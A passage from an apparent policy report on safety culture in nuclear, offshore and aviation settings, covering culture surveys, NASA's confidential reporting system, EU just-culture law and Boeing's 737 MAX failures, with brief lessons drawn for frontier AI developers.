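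Antonsen's *Assessing safety culture* compared the survey with two investigations of the blowout to see whether the survey had predictive value. The investigators had found serious weaknesses on a platform that had looked good in the survey a year earlier.

This could happen because a survey records what people say about their workplace, while investigators reconstruct what those people did. A crew may sincerely agree that safety comes first and still plan a job badly because the plan looks normal to them. Schein doubted that most surveys uncover such assumptions about what is normal.

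Hindsight may also have widened the gap. Norway's petroleum rules had referred to health, safety and environment culture since 2001, so investigators could easily label whatever they found as a culture problem. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015) warns that investigators who use culture as an explanation may stop looking for other causes too early.

Snorre A shows that a platform can score well on a safety culture survey and still have a blowout. A single case can't show how often surveys miss trouble, especially since researchers are unlikely to write a paper about a platform that scored well and had no blowout. The case is consistent with the American results, because a correlation of −0.3 allows for many exceptions.

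### When the score becomes the target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being reliable once people are rewarded for meeting it. Suppose the managers of the invented plant will get a bonus if every department scores at least 5. They could find and fix the problem in operations. They could also meet the target without fixing the problem or falsifying any answers. For example, they could hold the survey just after a pay rise, remind staff that a bad result would bring in more inspectors, or report operations and engineering as one department, which would score 5.5.

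The Millstone nuclear plant may have made its safety culture results look better by changing its definition of a trouble spot. It is hard to say how often companies manipulate their results, because a company that does so undetected still has a good score.

Much of the NRC's guidance on judging a licensee's survey guards against this kind of problem. Assessors check whether the wording steers people towards one answer, whether night-shift staff had an equal chance to take part, and whether managers left the room after introducing the survey team. They also check whether staff knew who would see the raw answers, and whether anyone has complained about the survey itself.

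NEI tries to make the numbers less important. It reports that panels have found the direction of a trend over 18 months more useful than thresholds or "health bands". When it revised the procedure in 2014, it wanted more self-critical discussion, because some sites had concentrated on reviewing data and charting trends.

Frequent assessments can also wear people out. INPO's evaluations of American plants also cover culture, and ideally take place in the years between a plant's own assessments. One of the two sites missing from the 2010 study asked to be left out because it was already taking part in another survey. The IAEA advises against starting an assessment when staff are stressed or feel they have been assessed too often. Staff will probably tolerate more questions if they can see that someone acted on their previous answers.

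### Finding trouble or certifying safety

A regulator would need a pass mark to certify a company's culture as safe, but Morrow and colleagues write that no established threshold separates a healthy safety culture from an unhealthy one. The IAEA's stronger claim, that each organisation's culture is unique and not directly comparable with another's, seems overstated, since Morrow and colleagues usefully compared 63 sites. Still, scores that raise the chance of guessing correctly from 50% to 60% do not justify telling the public that a particular plant is safe.

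Assessments are more useful for deciding where to look than for certifying that a plant is safe. A survey can reach people who would never file a complaint, and interviewers can start with a department that scores low. If the alarm is false, the plant loses a few days, whereas a mistaken certificate could leave a dangerous plant running. The National Academies repeat an earlier panel's view that survey metrics are "the least important aspect of culture assessment and change". They see the main benefit as starting conversations between managers and staff about how safety works in practice.

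A regulator can attach consequences to an assessment without setting a pass mark. In 2009, Norway's rail safety authority authorised the national railway infrastructure agency for three years, on condition that it improve its safety management, including its culture. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2017) reports that the agency hired the consultancy Det Norske Veritas to assess the culture, monitor the improvements and assess it again a year and a half later. Such a condition gives managers a reason to admit problems at the start and to want good news at the end, so it matters who chooses and pays the assessors. At Millstone, the NRC could veto the choice of assessors.

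A frontier AI developer could start using these methods now, and the EU's Code of Practice already mentions staff surveys. The developer would need to see the results for each team and have outsiders do the interviews. It would find it much harder to tell whether its scores predicted anything. Morrow and colleagues could test their scores because 63 sites kept the same records of shutdowns, errors and inspection findings. AI developers have no common set of safety records to compare scores with, and with only five companies, even a correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant.

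## Just culture and confidential reporting in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was flying through cloud towards Dulles airport, outside Washington. It still had 44 nautical miles to go when a controller cleared it for the approach. According to the FAA's *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, the captain remarked, "Eighteen hundred is the bottom," and the first officer began descending to 1,800 feet. That height was safe only close to the airport. It came from the side view on the crew's chart, which covered only the last six miles of the approach. The chart's overhead view gave a minimum of 3,400 feet further out. The captain noticed the higher figure on the way down but decided it did not apply, because the controller had cleared him for the approach. The aircraft hit a mountain about 25 miles short of the airport.

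Pilots had grown used to controllers guiding them by radar, and assumed that a controller who cleared them for an approach would mention any minimum altitude. Controllers believed that a crew navigating for itself, as this one was, was also responsible for staying clear of the ground. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, concluded in its 1975 report that neither the pilot nor the controller understood what the other was thinking.

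The United Airlines crew that made the same mistake six weeks earlier came down to 1,800 feet too soon but landed safely, as NASA's *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996) recounts. That January the airline had started a programme that let pilots report safety problems anonymously, and had promised not to punish anyone over what it learned. The crew studied the chart again after landing, realised how low they had been, and reported it. United contacted FAA staff at the Dulles tower and asked several of its other pilots to interpret the chart. They all read it correctly, so the airline sent the FAA no recommendations for changes. It did send its own pilots a notice, which TWA's pilots did not get, warning that the words "cleared for approach" generally "put the flightcrew on their own".

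The programme had worked inside United. Two or three people had admitted a mistake that nobody else might have noticed, and their colleagues heard about it within weeks. But the FAA had no formal system for collecting such reports from pilots and controllers, and there was no accepted way to pass them on to other airlines. Witnesses told the NTSB that people kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment.

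But the FAA had already heard about the underlying confusion through ordinary channels. The US Air Force raised it in 1967, and in July 1970 TWA itself wrote to the agency that the uncertainty about approach clearances was potentially disastrous. The FAA cautioned its controllers in an internal notice that December but cancelled it six months later. The NTSB found that the agency had not responded to concerns its users had expressed for years. Better reporting would have helped the TWA crew if it had brought them United's warning, but it could not have made the FAA act on warnings it already had.

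### Why NASA receives the reports

The NRC's rules on retaliation protect nuclear workers mainly from their employers. Aviation reporting systems also have to protect people from the regulator, because a pilot who reports a near miss is often admitting that she broke a rule, and the FAA can fine her or suspend her licence for it.

The FAA announced a reporting programme in the spring of 1975 and promised not to use the reports against the people who sent them. Many pilots and controllers did not trust the promise, according to *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* by William Reynard, a lawyer and pilot who directed the programme's successor from 1980 to 1996. The FAA asked NASA to take over because NASA researched human error and had no power to punish anyone in aviation. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for it and grants the immunity,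 while NASA receives and processes the reports.

Reynard distinguishes two kinds of immunity. "Use immunity" means that the authorities may not use a report as evidence against its writer. "Transactional immunity" means that the writer escapes a penalty in exchange for the report, even if the authorities can prove the violation by other means. The FAA offered both. In 1979 it wrote use immunity into its regulations and narrowed transactional immunity after a dispute over whether pilots should have it at all. Reynard thought that keeping the broader transactional immunity would eventually have ended both the waiver of penalties and the whole programme. He thought a reporting system might succeed without transactional immunity, but not without use immunity.

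### From a report to an alert

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction and levels off 1,000 feet too low. The controller notices and corrects her, and no other aircraft is nearby. That evening she fills in the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) form, which has a strip at the top for her name and contact details.

NASA's staff first check whether the report describes a crime or an accident. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, without removing the names. Her report describes neither, so it stays with NASA. Two analysts screen it within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. NASA's analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and one may call her to ask what the instruction sounded like or how tired she was.

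NASA then stamps the strip with the date and returns it to her without keeping a copy. The staff delete names and other details that could identify her or others involved, then destroy the original report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) states that nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

If a report reveals a hazard that can be fixed, NASA alerts the organisation responsible. In 2023 it sent an alert about the holding pattern, the loop that aircraft fly while they wait, at a navigation beacon called Gipper. An FAA office replied that the pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for the loop, that it was warning the control centre in Chicago, and that it expected to have the charts corrected by 5 October. Pilots and controllers had been working from different information, as they had in 1974, but this time someone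 reported the problem and the FAA responded before anyone was hurt.

NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) credits confidential reports with considerable influence on the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars airline crews from non-essential tasks and conversation during critical phases of flight. NASA cannot impose changes itself and relies on airports, airlines and the FAA to act on its alerts.

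The system generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in all. Few reports lead to an alert. In February 2026, NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports. In the system's first quarter of operation, it received 1,464 reports and issued 130 alerts, according to NASA's Charles Billings. The recipients answered 108 of those alerts and were taking action on 70.

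Most reports are useful mainly when combined with others. Reynard writes that his staff could never say which reports were trivial, because one that seemed unimportant alone might later help to reveal a real problem. NASA publishes selected reports in a searchable database and a monthly newsletter. According to NASA's *ASRS Database Online*, the agency does not check whether the reports are true, so an investigator can use them as leads but not as proof.

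### What the pilot gets in return

The FAA may already know about the pilot's mistake from the controller. It can then open a case against her without using her report, and it can find that she broke the rules. But under its 2021 policy, the FAA will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that she lacks the qualifications or competence to fly.
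- The FAA has not found her in violation in any enforcement action over the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the date when she learned or should have learned about it.

The stamped strip proves when the pilot reported. The short deadline gives pilots less time to wait to see whether the FAA has noticed before they decide to report. The five-year condition also makes the waiver hard to use twice within that period, because the FAA waives the penalty but the finding still stands. A pilot who made a second mistake three years later could have her licence suspended, even if she reported it the same day.

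"Inadvertent" is narrower than many pilots might expect. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which the NTSB, which hears pilots' appeals, agreed with a judge that a pilot's conduct was neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so the pilot got no waiver. A pilot deciding whether to report therefore cannot be sure of avoiding a penalty, but can be much surer that the FAA will not see the report unless it concerns a crime or an accident.

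The FAA needs to offer more for reports of near misses than for reports of accidents, because it may never hear of a near miss otherwise, whereas investigators will examine a crash whether or not the pilot reports it. Excluding accidents may still seem harsh, since the same slip can end in a near miss or a crash depending on luck.

### ASAP: the airline, the union and the regulator

Removing names from reports protects pilots but makes it harder to help them. NASA's analysts cannot send a pilot for training, and her airline may never learn that one of its procedures confused her. The FAA's Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) addresses this problem. Each participating company signs an agreement with the FAA and usually with the union for a group of its employees, such as pilots or mechanics. Those employees send their reports to an event review committee with one representative from each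 party to the agreement.

The committee decides by consensus whether to accept a report and what to do about it. For the missed altitude, it might ask the pilot to practise in a simulator and the airline to change how its crews repeat instructions to each other. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent safety organisation, the committee looks for safety problems even where the employee or the company has broken a regulation, and corrects the problems instead of punishing people. The programme does not cover crimes, drug or alcohol use, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety.

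Under this arrangement, the FAA hears about violations it would otherwise never have detected, the airline learns which of its procedures cause mistakes, and the union can stop managers from treating a confession as grounds for dismissal. The FAA's guidance on the programme, *AC 120-66C* (2020), explains that the agency forgoes enforcement when a company finds a violation, discloses it and promptly prevents a repetition. The FAA's inspector on the committee therefore has to accept that some people who broke the rules will face no penalty.

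Congress and the FAA have since made it easier to get a report accepted. The committee can now decide whether to accept late reports. Under a 2018 law reproduced in the FAA's *Acceptance of Voluntarily Provided Safety Information*, a report counts as valid unless there is reason to reject it. A company can circulate a report before the committee has reviewed it if it attaches a disclaimer. United's 1974 warning would have spread further if an FAA representative had helped decide what to do with it, though the FAA would still have had to pass it on to TWA.

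### The European rules

American airline staff mostly choose whether to use these systems, whereas many reports are compulsory in Europe. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which has applied since November 2015, covers "occurrences", events that endanger or could endanger an aircraft or people, including those that cause no harm. Pilots, controllers, mechanics, ground handlers and people who design or build aircraft must report any occurrence that is on an official list and may pose a significant risk. Organisations must also run a voluntary system for reports from anyone else and reports about anything that seems hazardous.

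| Who must act | What they must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The person who was involved or noticed | Report the occurrence, normally to the employer | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |
| The employer | Pass the report to the national aviation authority | 72 hours after becoming aware of it |
| The employer, if its analysis reveals a risk | Send the authority any preliminary results and planned action | 30 days after the person's report |
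| The same employer | Send the final results, where required | In principle, three months after the person's report |

The EU wrote just culture into law to protect people who must report their own mistakes. Under the legal definition, front-line staff and others are not punished for actions, omissions or decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", but they can be punished for gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

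Article 16 forbids employers from treating the author of a report, or colleagues named in it, worse because of what the report reveals about them. Employers must limit who sees these people's names and, after consulting staff representatives, write internal rules on just culture. The authorities may not use reports against these people in disciplinary or administrative proceedings. They also may not start proceedings over an unpremeditated or inadvertent breach of the law that they know about only from a report, except where national criminal law provides otherwise.

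These protections do not cover wilful misconduct. They also do not apply when someone shows a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" and a profound failure of professional responsibility, and this causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. An employer would find it hard to show this after an ordinary lapse of attention, however bad the result.

### A slip, a shortcut and a knowing violation

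Suppose a mechanic at the end of a night shift refits an oil cap but forgets to lock it. He remembers at home, calls the hangar and files a report. This was a slip, and Article 16 protects him. His employer can still act to improve safety, for example by adding a second check or changing the shift pattern, but it cannot cut his pay or pass him over for promotion because of the report.

Another mechanic is supposed to inspect aircraft tails from a raised platform. The hangar has one platform and four aircraft to inspect each night, so for years everyone has inspected the tails from the floor with a torch. One night she misses a dent, then finds it the following evening and reports both the dent and the shortcut. She knew the rule and chose not to follow it, which an employer might call a wilful violation. But the exception in Article 16 covers "wilful misconduct", which the regulation does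 not define. Her colleagues taught her the shortcut, it had always seemed to work, and managers had set a schedule that nobody could meet without it.

Article 16 is probably better read as protecting her. If the company punished her, the other mechanics would learn not to mention the torch, and the hangar would still have only one platform. INSAG took a similar view of nuclear plants when it supported punishment for deliberately breaching a procedure known to be workable. The EU regulation doesn't include the condition that the procedure be workable, so a company that wants to protect people in her position should say so in its internal rules.

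A third mechanic measures a crack, sees that it exceeds the limit and signs the aircraft off as fit to fly to avoid delaying the flight. Because he understood the risk and falsified the record, Article 16 does not protect him, even if he reports himself the next day. The main difficulty in such a case is proving what he knew, since he could claim that he misread the gauge.

Most arguments about just culture concern cases like the second, and they are less about the principle than about who decides whether a particular act was acceptable. Under the regulation, the employer usually decides first. An employee who disagrees can complain to a body that each member state must designate for this purpose.

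### Evidence that protection increases reporting

A Danish law passed in 2001 required pilots and air traffic controllers to report incidents, guaranteed them confidentiality and freedom from punishment, and made failing to report an offence. Reports from controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The number of incidents had clearly not risen 60-fold, so controllers must have been leaving most of them unreported. Because the law introduced the duty and the protections together, we can't tell from the rise how much each contributed.

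The European Commission's *Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) found a smaller rise across the EU. The central European database received just over 200,000 reports in 2015 and 291,458 in 2019. Reporting was already increasing as air traffic grew, so the Commission's consultants used earlier trends to forecast the number of reports without the regulation. The actual number was well above the forecast. The reports were also about 10% more complete.

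States were slower to set up protection for people who report than to set up the reporting systems. The Commission identified 11 states that had failed to designate a proper just culture body, to which employees can complain. It opened infringement cases against them, the first steps towards taking a state to the EU's court. One state then supplied evidence that it had complied, and the other cases were still open in February 2021. At an industry workshop, only 4 of 31 participants knew that their country had such a body.

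Reports were also less anonymous than intended. Most organisations removed names, but in a small company colleagues can often work out who was on duty when something happened. People who report to NASA are harder to identify because it mixes reports from the whole country.

The extra reports did not lead to a matching increase in action. National authorities told the European Commission that collecting and processing so many reports left little time to analyse them. Fewer than half of the participants in the industry workshop had taken preventive or corrective action based on their analysis, though nearly all used the results in other ways, such as in training. In another workshop poll, 23 of 25 respondents said it was unclear what the authorities did with reports after receiving them.

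This could eventually undermine the reporting itself. Reynard warned that most people would stop reporting if they saw no results. In his time, the ASRS sent everyone who reported a letter of thanks within days, along with the latest newsletter and two blank forms for future reports.

The Commission could not firmly conclude whether the regulation had reduced accidents. The rate in its data fell from 3.5 accidents per million flights before the regulation to 1.3 afterwards, but it had been falling since 2014, before the regulation applied, and other safety measures were taking effect at the same time. The Commission still concluded that the regulation had contributed "to some extent". That is plausible, because people must have fixed some of the reported hazards, but the Commission's figures show only that more people filed reports.

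The EU has since amended the system but kept its central protections. A 2018 law extended it to drones, although minor incidents with the smallest ones remain exempt. Since 2023, national authorities have had to grade the risk of each occurrence on a common European scale, which should help them find the serious cases among hundreds of thousands of reports.

### Prosecutors

Suppose a controller clears one aircraft to cross a runway while another is taking off. The second aircraft brakes in time. The controller reports the mistake, as EU law requires. The law bars his employer from punishing him for it and bars the aviation authority from using the report to take away his licence. But if his country treats negligently endangering an aircraft as a crime, a prosecutor may still be able to charge him.

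This has happened. Dutch prosecutors charged air traffic controllers after a near miss on a runway in Amsterdam in 1998, although nobody was hurt.

The EU acknowledged in the regulation's preamble that fear of self-incrimination may stop people from reporting, but it did not want to interfere unduly with national justice systems. Article 16 therefore applies "without prejudice to applicable national criminal law". Member states can choose whether to extend the ban on using reports as evidence to cover criminal trials.

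The EU asked aviation authorities to agree in advance with the courts and prosecutors on how they will handle reports. By 2021 only seven states had such an arrangement, and the European Commission found that some of these left out important details. Authorities blamed a lack of guidance and resources, and some regarded the arrangements as optional. Britain kept a version of the regulation after leaving the EU. Its rule against starting proceedings over a reported mistake applies to the Civil Aviation Authority, the aviation regulator, and does not mention prosecutors.

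International rules offer a similar compromise. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets standards that countries must follow unless they notify it of a difference. Its Annex 13 makes preventing accidents the sole purpose of an accident investigation. A country may release cockpit recordings or witness statements for other uses only if a designated authority decides that the benefits outweigh the likely harm to future investigations. Annex 19, which covers safety management, requires countries to set up voluntary reporting systems and protect what people report through them. It only recommends the same protection for mandatory reports.

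Annex 19 also has exceptions. An authority may release protected information if the facts reasonably indicate a crime, gross negligence or wilful misconduct, or if the information is necessary for a court case and the benefits of releasing it outweigh the harm. ICAO therefore allows prosecution but requires someone to consider how it might affect future reporting.

There is a good case for leaving prosecutors free to charge people who file reports. If a report gave complete immunity, a drunk pilot could escape trial by filing one before the police arrived. Victims' families may also want a public trial and distrust a system in which the industry and its regulator settle things in private. But most people who make an honest mistake cannot predict how a prosecutor will describe it, and a lawyer would probably advise them to say as little as possible.

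The seriousness of the conflict depends on how much a small risk of prosecution deters people from reporting. The European Commission found no sign that anyone had used the central database for anything except safety, and reports kept rising in countries that had no arrangement with their prosecutors. This suggests that people will report without complete protection. But the database leaves out the reports people decided not to write, and those may include the most serious mistakes, which are the most likely to be prosecuted. The American system has the same weakness, because NASA must pass on reports of crimes with the names attached.

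### What a number of reports can show

The number of reports depends on how many flights there are, how often something goes wrong and how often people report it. Suppose an airline has 200 reportable mistakes in a year and its staff report 30% of them, which gives 60 reports. The next year it has 150 mistakes, but staff trust the system more and report 60% of them. The airline then has 90 reports, 50% more than the year before, even though it had 25% fewer mistakes.

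NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received 107,879 reports in 2019 but only 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. By 2023 the total had risen to 106,087. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA sees the surge as a good sign. NASA may be right that people were willing to report, but much of the increase since 2020 must have come from the return of air traffic, and the 2023 total was still slightly below that of 2019.

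Changes in who reports are better evidence of willingness to report. In March 1996, the ASRS received 33 reports from everyone other than pilots and controllers, including flight attendants, mechanics and military staff. NASA was then looking for ways to get more flight attendants and mechanics to take part. In February 2026, those two groups alone sent 1,562 reports. Their work cannot have become that much more dangerous in 30 years. Some of the growth may also have occurred because companies can now forward copies of internal reports to NASA electronically.

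A fall in reports is more worrying, because it can look like an improvement in safety. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs an ASAP for smaller operators. Its *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) shows that monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June, and the regulatory violations among them fell from six to none. The foundation suggests that flying may have become safer, that winter weather and holiday traffic may have raised the earlier numbers, or that fewer people may have been taking part. The trade publication AIN (2025) thought lower participation could be the most likely explanation, because reporting to NASA had stayed high. That comparison is weak, because airline pilots send a large share of NASA's reports and most of the foundation's members are much smaller than airlines. The foundation's 292 members sent 1,072 reports in six months, an average of fewer than four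 each, so a few operators losing interest could have caused much of the decline.

Regulators who set a target for fewer reports would encourage silence. The EU forbids using information from reports to attribute blame, and the regulation's preamble says that countries should not use it to rank one another's safety. NASA likewise treats a report as a description of a hazard, and does not use the number of reports to estimate how often the hazard occurs.

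Aviation uses other records to find out how often something happens. Aircraft record their own speed, height and position, and radar tracks them. An airline can compare how many of its flights descended too fast with how many crews reported doing so. If its recorders show 50 such descents and its pilots reported five, it knows that most went unreported. The five reports are still useful because they can explain why a crew descended too fast, which the recorders cannot. A rising number of incident reports from a frontier AI developer would be just as hard to interpret without a separate record, such as complete logs of what its models did.

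## Safety culture at an aircraft designer: Boeing

Most of aviation's reporting rules, including just culture and NASA's reporting system, developed around pilots, controllers and mechanics, who work with aircraft that other people designed. A frontier AI developer is more like the aircraft designer, because its staff decide how a system behaves and its customers often cannot see those decisions. Boeing is an unusually well-documented example. After two of its aircraft crashed, congressional investigators obtained about 600,000 pages of records from the company, the FAA and others, and a panel of experts later interviewed its employees.

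### Employees who act for the FAA

The FAA has to approve each new aircraft design and each finished aircraft. It has too few staff to check everything, so for more than 50 years it has delegated some of the work to people in the industry, as other countries' regulators do. Under a programme the FAA set up in 2005, a company can form a unit of its own employees who approve designs, witness tests and inspect parts on the agency's behalf. Boeing joined in 2009, and its unit has more than 1,000 members. The FAA meant to leave well-understood, low-risk work to these employees while its own engineers concentrated on anything new or critical to safety.

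When a representative does FAA work, she is legally separate from Boeing and must act independently of it, but Boeing still pays her. Suppose she must decide whether to approve a test report the day before an important deadline. If she refuses, the programme slips, and the manager who rates her work at the end of the year may be one of the people who wanted her signature. A safety tester at an AI developer is in a similar position, but generally has no formal duty to a regulator to counter the pressure from her employer.

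*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how this worked in practice. In 2015 Boeing agreed to pay $12 million to settle FAA enforcement cases, after the agency found that some representatives were promoting the company's interests. Boeing promised that the two heads of the unit would "not advocate" for the company. In November 2016 Boeing surveyed the unit and received more than 520 responses. Of the representatives who answered, 39% said they had experienced undue pressure, most of them more than once. Some 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

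When members of Congress asked Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, about the 39% of surveyed employees who had felt undue pressure, he replied that 97% of those surveyed understood the process for reporting it. That suggests Boeing had taught the process well, but it also means that many of the employees under pressure knew how to report it and that the process had not protected them. The survey does not show how many of them gave in.

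### What employees knew about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically pushed the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle at which it met the air, but MCAS relied on only one of them.

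In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes pilots respond to such an event within four seconds. The result appeared in at least six later versions of an internal document, and at least four representatives knew of it. The House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and Boeing said no rule required it to share the document.

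Boeing had a strong financial reason to play MCAS down. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required existing 737 pilots to train for the MAX in a simulator. The discount could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million, including the aircraft Southwest had options to buy. In June 2013, Boeing employees noted that presenting MCAS as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". They planned to describe it as an addition to an existing system, and a representative agreed.

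Other employees asked the right questions. In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but Boeing kept the design. In June 2016, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings after a test flight, but colleagues discounted those concerns. An engineer asked whether MCAS's ability to activate repeatedly was a safety issue. A colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety", but added that a pilot fighting the system could end up with the aircraft badly out of trim.

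A ban on retaliation would not have solved this problem, because these people did speak up. Their colleagues answered them, and nobody took the question further. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved a more powerful version of MCAS in March 2016. He later told the committee's staff that he had not known it used one sensor, could activate repeatedly or had produced the alarming simulator result. Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. As with the control rods at Chernobyl, people at the designer knew about a danger that the operators were unaware of.

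On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches would stop it. After landing, the captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next day, another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, the same kind of failure brought down an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing 157 people.

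A fuller log entry by the first Lion Air crew might have saved the second, but the first crew's captain could not report a fault in a system he had never heard of. Near-miss reporting works badly when the designer has withheld information. After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA were quick to blame the pilots, although Boeing had created much of the environment they worked in, including the manual. At first, neither Boeing nor the FAA told other crews that MCAS existed. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies to AI the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's lesson that operator error is a product of the operator's environment.

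There are two reasons to be cautious about the committee's account. Engineers on a large programme raise many questions, and investigators working backwards from a crash will notice the ones that turned out to matter. Some of the evidence also concerns Boeing's culture in general rather than the causes of the crashes. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the 737 factory, warned the head of the 737 programme that schedule pressure was harming quality, and he later proposed halting production temporarily. By Pierson's account, the manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing did not slow the line, but the committee found no evidence that the production problems he described contributed to either crash.

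### What the expert panel found

In 2020 Congress ordered an expert review of safety culture at companies with delegated powers to certify large airliners. The review panel, which included specialists from NASA and the FAA, first met in March 2023. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (February 2024), contains 27 findings and 53 recommendations. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions. It also held more than 250 interviews of at least an hour each with Boeing and FAA employees.

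By then Boeing had set up a permanent safety committee on its board, appointed a chief aerospace safety officer and given representatives an ombudsperson to whom they could take concerns. It also had a safety management system (SMS), a set of company-wide processes for finding hazards, controlling the risks and checking that the controls work. In 2020 the FAA had accepted that this system met the intent of FAA standards. The panel agreed that the SMS procedures reflected American and international frameworks, but found a gap between senior managers and other staff on safety culture.

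| What Boeing had set up | What the panel found |
|---|---|
| Speak Up, an online portal for confidential reports, launched in 2019 | Employees distrusted its anonymity, were unsure which reporting system to use, and preferred to tell their managers |
| Investigations of safety reports | A manager could end up investigating a report from his own part of the company while also deciding pay and promotions there |
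| A separate reporting line for representatives, from 2021 | Some engineers had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones |
| Compulsory training in the SMS | Boeing counted who had finished the course but did not measure competence |
| Product safety as a factor in executives' bonuses | It made up about 4% of the annual award for 2022 |

The new reporting line had reduced opportunities to retaliate against representatives, but managers could still do so through pay or layoff rankings. Some representatives said that after they raised concerns, their managers treated them differently or moved them to work they had not asked for. The panel asked for figures showing whether Boeing's changes to the unit had worked, but the company did not provide any.

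Employees' preference for telling a manager is not a bad sign in itself, because a good manager can often fix a problem the same day. But the panel could not verify that anyone recorded and resolved these concerns systematically, and people who filed formal reports did not always learn the outcome. The 2016 questions about MCAS had ended in much the same way.

The panel also noticed that Boeing had changed how it described safety. In its SMS policy of April 2022, the company said "we make safety our top priority". In January 2023 the FAA proposed that manufacturers adopt a code of ethics making clear that safety is the highest priority. In August 2023 Boeing changed its phrase to "safety is our foundation". This change is easy to overinterpret, and the panel thought such phrases would be hard to regulate.

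The panel had stronger evidence that fear and confusion existed than of how common they were. It did not publish the share of interviewees who feared retaliation, and it settled its criteria for judging the answers after the interviews. Surveys of this kind predict safety only modestly, and the unions that ran some of them had interests of their own. But some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which would more likely make people guarded than critical.

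Boeing responded that it supported the panel's work and had taken important steps since 2019 but had more to do, according to *Boeing's Safety Culture Faulted by F.A.A. in New Report*. In its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone, and said it was tracking each one.

### The door plug and the rule for manufacturers

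On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a door plug covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9. The aircraft had left Portland, Oregon, about six minutes earlier and was climbing through 14,830 feet. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout*.

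Four bolts that should have held this "door plug" were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft in October 2023. Workers had opened the plug for a repair and closed it again without the bolts. Boeing had no record of who did so. Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chair, said that Boeing had relied on "a single point of failure", a person who did not file a record (Michigan Public, 2025). Boeing had a procedure, but its other defences depended on someone following it.

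The NTSB concluded that Boeing's safety management system had been inadequate in the two years before the accident and had not identified risks in advance. The system was voluntary, and the FAA did not formally oversee it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Boeing had promised to introduce the system in its 2015 settlement, but investigators found that it had been in place for only two years when the company built the aircraft. The FAA audited Boeing's manufacturing more than 50 times a year but had no clear standards for what the audits should cover, and it routinely discarded inspection records after five years.

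The FAA had required certain airlines to have a safety management system (SMS) since 2015. In April 2024, as Congress had directed, it extended the requirement to manufacturers that hold approvals for both the design and production of an aircraft. Boeing had opposed a mandate in 2009, telling the agency that it expected only small benefits to its own safety. The new rule gives the FAA a requirement it can enforce. But Boeing's earlier system had already satisfied the FAA on paper, so the rule's effect depends largely on how closely inspectors examine the way employees use the system.

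The panel doubted that the FAA was ready for that job. Full culture assessments are unlikely to make up for this because, according to the National Academies, the FAA's safety office judged them too demanding for routine oversight. The office instead added prompts to its inspection software for inspectors to record signs of a weak culture. With these prompts, inspectors might notice a poorly run meeting, but probably not an engineer's unanswered email about a sensor.

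### What has changed since

In June 2025 Homendy said that Kelly Ortberg, who had become Boeing's chief executive the previous summer, had made many safety improvements but that more remained to be done (OPB, 2025). The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* lists a recommendation for another independent review of the company's safety culture, so investigators evidently did not consider the first panel's review sufficient.

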